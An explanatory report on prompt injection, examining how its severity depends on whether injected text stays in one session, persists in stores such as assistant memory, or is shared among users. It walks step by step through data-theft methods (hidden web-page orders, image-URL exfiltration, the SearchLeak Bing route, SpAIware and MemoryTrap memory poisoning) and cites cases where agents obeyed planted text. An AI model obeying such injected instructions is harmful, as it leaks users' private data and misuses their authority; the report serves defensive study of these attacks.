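# How the severity of prompt injection depends on where data is kept and who shares it

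## What is prompt injection, and what do local, stored and shared data mean?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. The name dates from 2022. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) gives an early example, a small translation program that put a fixed instruction to translate into French before whatever a user typed and sent both to the model GPT-3. When a user typed a request for eighteenth-century pirate speech instead, GPT-3 produced it.

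A prompt injection that only makes an assistant translate text into pirate speak does little harm. Prompt injection can do more harm when the assistant can open a mailbox or reads a file that forty colleagues edit. The difference depends little on the wording of the injected text and more on how long the text survives, whose assistants read it later, and what those assistants are allowed to read and do.

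### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A database takes commands in a language called SQL, and a programmer can give it a customer's name in a slot whose contents it will never run as a command, whatever characters they include. A language model has no such slot. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but nothing in how the model works ensures that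 it treats the CV that way.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in a role tag showing whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to rank these sources in an "instruction hierarchy". According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), such hierarchies reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't remove it, and most of the tests were run on models alone rather than in working deployments.

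*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation of why the tags work so poorly. The four models it tested judged where text came from largely by how it sounded. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activations which role it assigned to each token. They trained the probes on the same neutral text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, the probes still registered user text at 76 to 88% across the four models, and tool text never above 20%.

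The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to send away a file, keeping the command fixed and varying the words around it. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim) was 2% where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. The four probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether larger ones work the same way is an open question.

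The best commercial models now resist prompt injection far better than GPT-3 did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, from a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is comparing its own product with a rival's, so the ranking deserves some caution. If each of fifteen attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured 20.0% is well below that, so attacks seem to succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

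The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* raises the possibility that the problem is nearly solved, citing another Anthropic test in which no attack on a browsing assistant succeeded in 129 scenarios. The article also notes that this result needed two protective layers around the model, and that 3.7% of attempts got through without them. David C doubts that a complete fix will ever come, because every proposed remedy imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The test results do not refute him, since they show that models now usually disobey injected text but do not guarantee that they always will.

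### Direct and indirect injection, and what tools add

In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as in the pirate case. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in content that the model reads for someone else, as the job candidate does. Usage varies, and Anthropic's definition covers only instructions hidden in what an agent's tools return, which excludes the pirate case. An indirect attacker does not need an account with the assistant or knowledge of who the victim is, because one text in a public page or shared document can reach any assistant that processes it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists browsing agents, the search features of ordinary chatbots, and small programs that extract product data from shop listings among the exposed systems.

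In this report, an assistant is a model connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as one to search a mailbox. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the same stream of text. The assistant's authority is what it may read and do on the user's behalf. An exit channel is any route by which data can leave, such as a web request, an email or a public post.

Willison considered prompt injection a nuisance when a program shows its output only to the person who typed the input, because that person can do little harm by tricking it. His example of a dangerous case was an email assistant that receives a message telling it to forward the most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence. The attacker uses email to deliver the instructions, and the assistant can both read the private messages and send them out. Removing its ability to send mail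 would not prevent every leak, because a chat program that displays an image has to request it from a web address. If the injected text gets the model to write private data into that address, the request sends the data to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. This worst case is an upper limit on the harm, not an estimate of how often attacks reach it.

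### Sessions, stores and three separate properties

A session is one bounded run of an assistant. While it lasts, the model works from a context, which is all the text currently before it. At the end the system discards that context, together with any injection that existed only there. A store is anything that outlives a session and that a later session can read, such as a memory feature, a folder of files, a database, a mailbox or a saved chat history. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the relation between them in one line, given here without its indices:

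C = A(I, H, p, q)

At a given step, a procedure A assembles the context C from the operator's instructions I, the history H of the present session, the current input q and any material p that the system has fetched from its stores. H and q last only until the session ends, whereas p may include text that somebody wrote months earlier. Stored text has no effect until it enters the context again, a step called incorporation. Some systems load certain files at the start of every session, and others load an item only when a search finds it or the model opens the file.

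A stored injection enters a data store in one session and takes effect in a later one. It can begin as a direct or an indirect injection. Xie and colleagues made such attacks work against all five models they tested.

Local data sit on the user's device rather than on a server. Stored data last longer than one session. Data are shared when they serve several users, through their own assistants or through a common one, whereas only one user's assistant reads a private store. These properties combine quite freely, so "local, stored and shared" is not a scale on which each step is worse than the one before.

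| Example | Location | Lifetime | Readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of a model running on a laptop | Device | One session | One user |
| Context of an unsaved chat with a hosted assistant | Server | One session | One user |
| Text file on a laptop | Device | Possibly years | One user |
| Assistant's memory in a personal online account | Server | Until someone deletes it | One user |
| Unsaved group chat with an assistant taking part | Server | One session | Several users |
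| Team folder copied to each member's laptop | Device and server | Until someone deletes it | Several users |

Location is probably the most misleading of the three. It matters for other security questions, such as who could break into the machine, but an assistant that can open a file on a laptop may also be able to send it elsewhere. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a local file of secrets and the ability to run commands, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload the file. Most of the models nearly always ignored the order in its plain form, but one uploaded the file in 26% of attempts.

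The people who can write to a store may also differ from those who can read it. A mailbox is private by the definition above, but anyone who knows the address can put text into it.

### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Web security has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many web pages contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts a script into a page on someone else's site. IEEE's *Cross-site Scripting* explains that the browser cannot, on its own, tell this script from the site's legitimate scripts.

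In the mildest form of cross-site scripting, a user pastes a script into his own browser and runs it against himself. Direct prompt injection in a private chat is much like this. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, most injections in simple applications affect only the person who typed them. Reflected cross-site scripting needs a separate victim, and each request harms one person. *Types of Cross-Site Scripting*, a reference page from the web-security foundation OWASP, defines it as an attack in which the site immediately returns part of a request, in an error message or a list of search results, without saving it. The nearest equivalent in prompt injection is a doctored document that one user's assistant summarises once. In stored cross-site scripting, the site saves the attacker's text, for example in a comment field, and delivers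 it to every later visitor.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to assistants that browse the web, under the name "cross-site prompting". In its example, Alice asks her assistant to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop. Eve has left a review containing instructions to reply to it with Alice's card details. Alice has saved nothing and her session may last only minutes, but the shop keeps the review, and the next customer's assistant will read it too. The shop's page is the shared store, and its reply form is the exit channel.

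There was similar confusion about location in cross-site scripting. For years web developers described stored, reflected and browser-based ("DOM-based") scripting as three separate types. Because these types overlapped, researchers began in about 2012 to classify attacks in two ways, as server or client and as stored or reflected. OWASP also describes a possible attack in which the malicious script is stored permanently in the victim's browser and never reaches a server.

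The comparison holds for who is exposed to the attacker's text and when, but not for the remedy. A site can escape untrusted text by recoding the characters that would begin a script, so that the browser displays them instead of running them. OWASP recommends this kind of encoding as the easiest and strongest defence in most server-side cases. Prompt injection can't be escaped in this way because English has no characters that begin an instruction. "Send the minutes to Anna by Friday" could be an ordinary line in meeting notes or part of an attack.

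Specialists disagree about how far prompt injection should be treated like SQL injection. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) presents it as a modern form of the classical web injections, and NVIDIA advises developers to sanitise what enters a database much as they would against SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. His argument is stronger wherever a store holds free text. NVIDIA's advice works best for narrow fields such as book titles, where developers can set a length limit and a fixed format that would be impossible for a notebook.

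A browser runs a valid script every time, whereas a model follows injected text only sometimes, so neither the attacker nor the defender can be certain what it will do. A browser can also isolate outside scripts from the rest of the page in a sandboxed frame, but an assistant has to bring outside text into the same context as everything else it is working on, which may include the contents of a mailbox.

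### A notes assistant in three versions

A hypothetical notes assistant reads the documents and web pages a user opens, writes notes on them and answers questions from the notes. It can also search the user's mailbox and send email in the user's name. Three versions of this assistant have the same model and tools and differ only in what happens to the notes. The first discards them when the session ends. The second saves them in a private account. The third saves them in a workspace shared by 40 people, where each person's assistant reads all the notes and acts with that person's authority.

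| Version | Who can write text that the assistant reads as notes | Who reads the notes | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes discarded after the session | The user, and the authors of anything opened in that session | The user's assistant, until the session ends | The user, and people whose messages are in the mailbox |
| Notes saved in a private account | The user, and the authors of anything opened in any session so far | The user's assistant, in every later session | The same people, possibly months later |
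| Notes saved in a workspace of 40 | All 40 members, and the authors of anything that any member has opened | The assistants of all 40 | Any member, and people whose messages are in any member's mailbox |

Every row lists outsiders as writers, although none of them has an account. They can write to the notes because the assistant summarizes their documents, and a summary can include an instruction along with the facts. Moving the private account's notes from the provider's server to the user's laptop would not change that account's row.

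In the workspace, unlike in the private versions, the attacker could also be a colleague. A new intern and the finance director write in the same notes, but the finance director's assistant can open a mailbox that the intern's cannot.

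## How much harm can an injection do within one session and one user's data?

An attacker can do the least with the notes assistant that discards its notes, but a single session is long enough to copy private email. The possible harm depends first on whether the user or someone else wrote the injected text.

### Users who inject their own assistants

If an assistant reads only one user's files and acts only in that user's name, the user gains little by injecting it, because he can already open the files himself. He can sometimes extract the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Akamai's *Prompt Leaking Risks and Prevention Guide* gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in its early days disclosed its internal rules and its codename, "Sydney". Akamai points out that such rules can help an attacker find ways around a model's safety features.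 If the operator keeps passwords and trade secrets out of the system prompt, a leak does the operator little other harm and does not harm other users.

An injection can also harm the operator when the assistant holds something that belongs to the operator. The security firm Intruder found chatbots open to anyone on the internet that ran on Flowise, a program for assembling chatbots from ready-made parts. One of them had a large collection of saved credentials. Flowise did not show their values to visitors, but Intruder warns that an attacker might still get the bot's tools to use them and extract sensitive information. This is the confused deputy again, with the user as the outsider and the operator as the victim.

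The other exception is an assistant whose actions can affect other people. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* describes a hypothetical insurer's assistant that reads claims and can issue payments. A claimant hides a line in his claim that declares it verified and orders a payment of €4,800 to his account, and the assistant pays. Injected text might also tell the assistant to look up every past claim, one at a time, through a service that charges per request. This would increase the insurer's bill and eventually lead the service to block further requests, including those for honest claimants. These are indirect injections, because the assistant reads the claim for the insurer, but a claimant typing into the insurer's chat window could try the same attacks.

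Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, and the insurer it describes is hypothetical. But attackers do target agents that companies run. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists prompt injection against agent frameworks as one of three patterns the security firm observed.

### The three conditions for data theft

An outsider usually has to rely on indirect injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let such an outsider steal data: the assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. The notes assistant meets all three even when it saves nothing. Suppose that a web page contains hidden text telling it to find password-reset emails and forward them to a stranger. The theft then takes five steps:

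1. The user opens the page and asks for notes on it.
2. The software puts the page's text, including the hidden order, into the context.
3. The model obeys the order and writes a request to search the mailbox.
4. The software runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the context.
5. The model writes a request to email those messages to the stranger, and the software sends them.

If the assistant has no access to the mailbox, it cannot run the search in step 4 or reach the password-reset emails. The attacker could still ask for whatever the user has typed during the session, which may be private too. He can also get the assistant to ask the user for more. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes a demonstration in which an injected assistant needed no private data at the start. It produced a web page with a form that fitted the user's request, and when the user filled it in, the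 page sent the answers to an address the researchers controlled.

If the assistant never reads text from outsiders, step 2 brings in no hidden instructions and the attack does not begin. Of the three removals, only this one also prevents the other harm an outsider could do, but it sacrifices the most usefulness, since people want such assistants largely to read what others have written. The conditions can also be hard to separate. For an email assistant, such as the "Email-Bot" in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, the mailbox is both the private data and the attacker's way in. Willison's example of a single tool that met all three conditions was a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

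Without an exit channel, the assistant can still find the emails in step 4 but cannot deliver them in step 5. Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, considers the exit channel generally the easiest condition to remove, and vendors seem to agree. His 2025 essay lists fourteen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025. He reports that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing the route out. Closing every route out of the notes assistant takes more than removing the email tool and blocking images, because a tool that fetches web pages can also carry data out in an address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

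An assistant with no exit channel can still do damage. The hidden text could make the notes assistant omit a penalty clause from its notes on a contract, and the user might then sign the contract. If the assistant could delete mail, the text could make it empty the inbox. The false insurance claim requires no confidential data, only an untrusted document and a tool that pays money. Security engineers sort such harms under confidentiality, integrity (nobody makes unauthorised changes) and availability (the system keeps working). Blue41 argues that the trifecta covers only confidentiality.

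Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts this limit. He wrote that the trifecta leaves out "other, even nastier risks", and he welcomed Meta's rule because it includes them. Under that rule, an unsupervised agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. Willison soon added a correction. Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe, and he objected that this pair can cause harm even when the agent has no access to anything sensitive. The insurer's assistant illustrates this, at least if the payment system itself doesn't count as sensitive.

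None of this shows how often an attack will succeed. In Anthropic's tests, the best models of 2026 ignored nearly all injected text, so Willison's June 2025 claim that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent that met his three conditions is too strong for them. Willison also argues that if a defence stops 99% of attacks, a determined attacker will find the other 1%. This is persuasive when an attacker can easily make many attempts and would gain access to a mailbox, but less so for an assistant that sees one outside document a week and can only write notes.

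### Whether local processing contains the damage

Running the model on an organisation's own machines does not prevent the leak in the five steps above, because the email in step 5 goes to the stranger wherever the model runs. Some organisations hope to avoid such leaks this way, reasoning that text cannot leak if it never goes to an AI company's servers.

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports tests of two products, Mozilla's Tabstack and Cotypist. Tabstack is a cloud service that browses the web for AI agents, and Cotypist is a Mac program that suggests the user's next words with a model running on the device. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes test attacks on the desktop app of Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally.

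| Test | What the researchers planted | What reached the attacker | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabstack | Invisible text on a web page | The user's message and the conversation so far | Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June 2026, and Brave checked it |
| Cotypist | Instructions in a document on the Mac | Nothing, as far as Brave reports | The makers confirmed the problem on 2 June 2026; Brave reports no fix |
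| Ollama, fake page | Tiny white text on a web page | Login details that the user typed in | Unpatched when PromptArmor published on 28 May 2026 |
| Ollama, web search | Different hidden text on the same page | Data from documents that the user had uploaded | The same |

Brave asked Tabstack to summarise a page. Hidden text on the page told the agent to open a form on another site, enter the conversation history and submit it. The agent did so without asking for confirmation, and never produced the summary. In its written reasoning, it treated the page's instructions as part of the task. Brave places this at the high end of the possible damage, which is a fair judgement of what an agent with a browser can do. The test itself took little of value, because the conversation contained only a request for a summary and a record of the agent's own actions.

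A planted instruction made Cotypist suggest "BANANA" to someone typing about the weather in London. Brave also got it to suggest the user's credentials in the middle of his text. The credentials appear only on the user's own screen unless he presses Tab to accept them and then sends the text to someone. Brave concludes that local products are as exposed to injection as cloud ones, and perhaps more so, because local models are usually less capable and may be worse at recognising a malicious instruction.

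Tabstack runs in the cloud and can act on its own, whereas Cotypist runs locally and can only suggest words, so comparing them cannot show how much location contributes to the harm. Brave attributes the smaller damage to the fact that Cotypist cannot act on its own. Brave makes a browser that competes with Mozilla's, but the vendors of Tabstack and Cotypist both confirmed that its account was accurate. A better test of location would be a program that runs models locally and can also send data out, and Ollama comes close.

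In the Ollama attacks, the user asked about an online guide that contained hidden text. The model then included HTML, the code behind web pages, in its answer. Ollama's chat window displayed this as a working page instead of plain text, so the attacker's site covered the whole interface and showed a login prompt. Quitting and reopening the app did not remove the fake page. PromptArmor also found three ways to take data without any further action by the user: HTML that loads outside content, images in the model's answers, and the web-search tool. In its worked example, the model put data from the user's uploaded documents into a web address on the attacker's server and requested that address with the search tool. PromptArmor reported the problems to Ollama in December 2025 and followed up four times without getting a reply.

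In *Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, PromptArmor argues that neither the model, which it does not name, nor the model's location matters. The chat window would have sent the same request wherever the HTML came from. The remedy is to make the app show HTML as plain text, or to stop it from contacting outside sites when it displays an answer. PromptArmor lists 20 flaws that it found in business AI products and attributes none of them to where the model ran. Eight involved images in the assistant's output. PromptArmor chose the 20 from its own work and sells a service that tracks such flaws, so the list is weak evidence of how common each type is. But the same weakness did turn up in both cloud products and a local one.

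Brave blames models for mixing instructions with data in one context, whereas PromptArmor blames software for handling the model's output carelessly. Data theft requires both faults, so correcting either would stop it. Developers can fix the output handling today, but nobody knows how to stop the mixing completely. Even with perfect output handling, the chat window would still display false answers caused by an injection.

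Local processing does reduce other risks. PromptArmor mentions that users no longer have to worry about a break-in at the AI provider or how long it keeps their data, and that a company can keep data in its own region where the law requires it. An experiment by the security firm Dragos suggests that worrying about providers is justified. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords*, researchers led by HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials to AI providers over five months. Data from at least three providers leaked. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. Some resellers could read customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.

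Those leaks happened because the prompts passed through other companies' systems, not because of an injection. Running the model on the user's own machine would have prevented them, though the user would then have new responsibilities, such as checking that a downloaded model file contains no malware. Cutting off network access does help against injection, because an offline laptop cannot send anything to an attacker during the session. But most people want their assistant to look things up online, which requires a connection.

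### SearchLeak, a theft in one click

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that can search a user's email, calendar and files, as well as any of the organisation's documents that the user has permission to open. The attack combined three weaknesses and needed no stored text.

The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with instructions in the link's search query. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions as if the victim had typed them as a prompt. It found an email, copied its title, and put the title into the web address of an image in its answer.

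Microsoft had foreseen that an answer might contain dangerous HTML. Its safeguard converted the answer to plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. Because Copilot displays its answers as it generates them, the victim's browser requested the image and leaked the title before the safeguard took effect.

Microsoft's page also let the browser load images only from approved sites, which included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, but not the attacker's server. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from the address it is given. The attacker's instructions therefore pointed the image at Bing and gave Bing an address on the attacker's server that contained the email's title. When the browser loaded the image, Bing requested that address, and the title appeared in the attacker's logs.

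Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses, and Willison's conditions explain why. The link brought in untrusted text, Copilot's search supplied private data, and the image and Bing together gave the data a way out. Two of the three weaknesses concerned that way out, and fixing either would have stopped this theft even if Copilot had kept obeying text in links.

Most indirect injections arrive in a document or web page, which the software can label as outside material. Here the attacker's text arrived as the user's own query, the q in Xie and colleagues' formula. An instruction hierarchy that ranks the user above web pages would probably not have helped, because the text already had the user's rank. This attack resembles reflected cross-site scripting more closely than a doctored document does, because both this attack and reflected cross-site scripting use the victim's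 own click to deliver the attacker's text to a trusted site.

Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line. Many services put login codes there, and a thief who gets a code before it expires can use it to take over an account. The injection ends within seconds and leaves nothing behind in Copilot, but the attacker may keep the account for months. Varonis infers from Copilot's permissions that an attack could also reach other data, such as salaries and acquisition plans. The inference is sound, although copying a whole mailbox would probably take many requests because a web address can hold only a limited amount of text.

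Eleven days earlier, Microsoft had published its own notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which rates the flaw "Critical" but gives it only 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard scale for rating software flaws. The score is this low partly because the victim has to click. An otherwise identical attack that needed no action from the victim would score 7.5. Microsoft recorded no attacks that used the flaw, and said that it had already fully mitigated the problem and that customers had nothing to do. A hosted service is safer than a local program in this respect, because Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once, whereas a fix for a desktop app like Ollama helps only the people who install it.

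Injections have also sent data out through approved sites in other products. In January 2026, Willison reported that the email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. An injected email got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including legal and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix.

Varonis had already used the link trick against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click theft from Copilot Personal, which the company disclosed in August 2026.

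## What changes when the injected text is stored and read again later?

SearchLeak stored nothing in Copilot, so an attacker needed another click to get a second email. If injected text adds even one sentence to an assistant's memory, the attacker no longer needs that click, because the assistant can read the sentence in any later session, long after the user has closed the page it came from.

Suppose that in March, a user of the notes assistant that saves its notes in a private account opens a supplier's web page that an attacker has tampered with. Hidden text on the page gives a new bank account for invoices, and the assistant copies the number into its notes. In June, the user asks for an email telling the accounts department where to pay the supplier, and the assistant copies the number from its notes into the email. It opened no web page in June, so anyone checking that session for outside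 content would find none. Meta's Rule of Two, which limits what an agent may combine within one session, would help in June only if somebody had classified the assistant's own notes as untrustworthy input.

### The four stages and the success formula

Xie and colleagues divide an attack of this kind into four stages:

1. Injection: the agent reads the attacker's text.
2. Persistence: something derived from that text enters a store and outlasts the session.
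3. Incorporation: a later session loads the stored item into the model's context.
4. Activation: the item changes what the model writes or does in the way the attacker wanted.

The attacker in the study has no privileged access and can supply text only through ordinary channels, such as a message or a web page. He cannot edit the store himself, force the system to load an item, or know what the user will ask for later. AgentPoison, an older attack, required direct access to the agent's knowledge base, but later attacks such as MINJA have used only ordinary queries. The stored text may differ from the attacker's wording, because an assistant may summarise a page before saving anything from it.

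Three measured rates then give the overall chance of success:

end-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate

The write rate covers the first two stages and is the share of attempts that leave the attacker's content in a store. The incorporation rate is the share of those items that a later session loads, and the activation rate is the share of loaded items that achieve the attacker's aim. Each rate is calculated only from attempts that passed the previous stage. Multiplying the rates cancels the intermediate counts and leaves successful attempts divided by all attempts, so the formula holds even if the stages influence one another.

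On finance tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the attacker's content to a store in 98.8% of attempts. The later session loaded 98.7% of those items, and 75.4% of the loaded items had the intended effect. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 73.5%. The paper reports 73.6%, a difference that rounding could explain.

Xie and colleagues measured these rates with 486 test cases in e-commerce, travel and finance. Their agent resembled OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, and had a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools in each domain. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save something. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept only the stored state and started a new session with a harmless request from the victim. They tested five models and repeated every case three times.

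| Model and domain | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, finance | 98.8% | 98.7% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| GLM-5.1, e-commerce | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, e-commerce | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, travel | 85.0% | 69.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Average of all models and domains | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

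GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B had fairly similar totals in e-commerce for opposite reasons. GLM-5.1 usually saved nothing, but whenever an item was in its context the attack worked. Llama-3.1-8B saved almost everything and then often made no use of it. A test that reported only the final success rate would hide this difference. (The three average rates multiply to about 43%, not 41.9%, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages.)

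The 41.9% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. They included no Claude model, and one they did include, Llama-3.1-8B, is a small model from 2024. Many of the rates for one model and one kind of aim are exact multiples of one ninth, which suggests about nine cases behind each, so the differences between individual models are rough. The study is better evidence about the stages than about how often today's best assistants would fail.

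### How text gets into a private store

When a write failed in this study, the usual reason was that the model refused outright, which accounted for 71.3% of the failures. In 2024, a web page could get ChatGPT to write to its memory without any such refusal. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how he used this against ChatGPT's Mac app:

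1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page or document containing the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT obeyed them and called its memory tool, which saved an order to add an image to its answers and to put the user's words in the image's web address.
3. Every new chat loaded this memory.
4. Whenever the app displayed the image, which could be invisible, it sent part of the conversation to the attacker's server.

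After the user opened the page just once, everything he typed or received leaked. Rehberger (2024) adds in *Trust No AI* that OpenAI had decided not to ask users for approval before ChatGPT saved a memory.

Rehberger had first reported the exit channel, which leaked data through images, to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses, but the check ran in the user's app, and the Mac app was released without it. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration of continuous data theft, and in September OpenAI fixed the app. The fix closed only the exit channel and, as Embrace The Red points out, websites could still plant any memories. Xie and colleagues cite Herrador and Rehberger's 2026 journal article on SpAIware as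 evidence that attackers can reach memory through a system's normal use.

OpenAI was right that a false memory cannot steal anything without a way to send data out, but it can still do harm. Rehberger's paper mentions a planted memory that made ChatGPT refuse all further answers, and companies have since used planted memories for commercial purposes.

In 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were hiding instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, as in SearchLeak. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. In 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were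 real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links, so a website owner needs no technical skill. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This is good evidence that people outside research laboratories try to plant memories, but much weaker evidence about whether they succeed, because Microsoft counted prompts, not clicks or saved memories. Microsoft also reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The count probably misses many buttons, since it covers only links that turned up in email. The attempts Microsoft found were advertising, and its more alarming examples, such as a small firm losing its reserves on a cryptocurrency platform, are hypothetical. Microsoft also warns that a site an assistant remembers as trustworthy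 may carry comments from strangers, and that the assistant might give those comments the same trust.

Text can also enter a store without a model writing it. Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an attack that Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* calls MemoryTrap. The user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project, and agreed when it offered to install the packages the project needed. One package contained an installation script, which is ordinary code that runs automatically. The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that the attacker's command ran before each prompt and added its output to the model's context. Another change turned automatic memory back on at the next launch if the user had turned it off.

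Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. The researchers then planted bad security advice and asked Claude Code where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid service. It recommended writing the key directly into source code that the developer would share with others, and gave no warning.

Anthropic's position was that the user, and any script running as the user, may change these files, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable, since a script with those permissions could have stolen the API key itself, and Cisco concedes that its way in was not new. But changing the memory also gave the attacker lasting influence over the agent's advice in projects unrelated to the infected one, which a user who approves an installation for one project does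 not expect. Anthropic did stop Claude Code from putting user memories in its system prompt, starting with version 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the leaders of OWASP's work on memory poisoning, describes MemoryTrap as a routine developer workflow that turned into persistent prompt injection. That description fits the later sessions better than the break-in, which needed no injection.

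Some users add the injected text themselves. Coding agents read instruction files, which are plain text files on the user's device that set out a project's rules. Developers share popular ones in public repositories. A developer who copies one adopts every line in it, including any he has not read.

Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider's text gets into a private store when no script or careless copy puts it there. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied instruction files in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They first tried to get the agents to overwrite these files with hostile text from outside. This rarely worked, even though the rules in their test workspace told the agent to save anything that might be useful later, including things the user had never mentioned. They give no success rate for these attempts, and for the rest of the study they planted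 the text in the files directly.

Attacks succeeded far more often in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 288 cases. In one case, an imported note tells the agent to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries, although the records name Northstar Travel. When the hostile rule came from outside content like this, the four combinations of agent and model kept it in 75 to 92% of attempts.

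The two studies used different tasks and models. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang and colleagues gave agents a task that explicitly called for adopting a workflow convention, and prompted them once more if they had not saved the rule. In separate tests with one exposure and no second prompt, the share that kept the rule was only 15 to 60%, although those tests also differed in other ways. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *MemHarmBench* is therefore the better guide to what happens when a user tells an agent to adopt a colleague's conventions without noticing that one of them is hostile. When a user only wants a web page summarised, the failed attempts in *Bad Memory* are probably more representative, at least for recent coding agents.

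### Which stores bring the text back

Whether an agent sees injected text again after it is stored depends largely on how the system uses the store. Xie and colleagues found that stores the agent loads by default returned the attacker's content 100% of the time, while stores it has to search returned it about half the time. In 79.4% of the cases where the content was not returned, the agent had never run the search.

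A file that loads automatically is a better target for prompt injection. In the version of Claude Code that Cisco attacked, the first 200 lines of a memory file went into the system prompt, so text injected into those lines was certain to be read again and had the highest rank in the instruction hierarchy. Anthropic's change lowered that rank.

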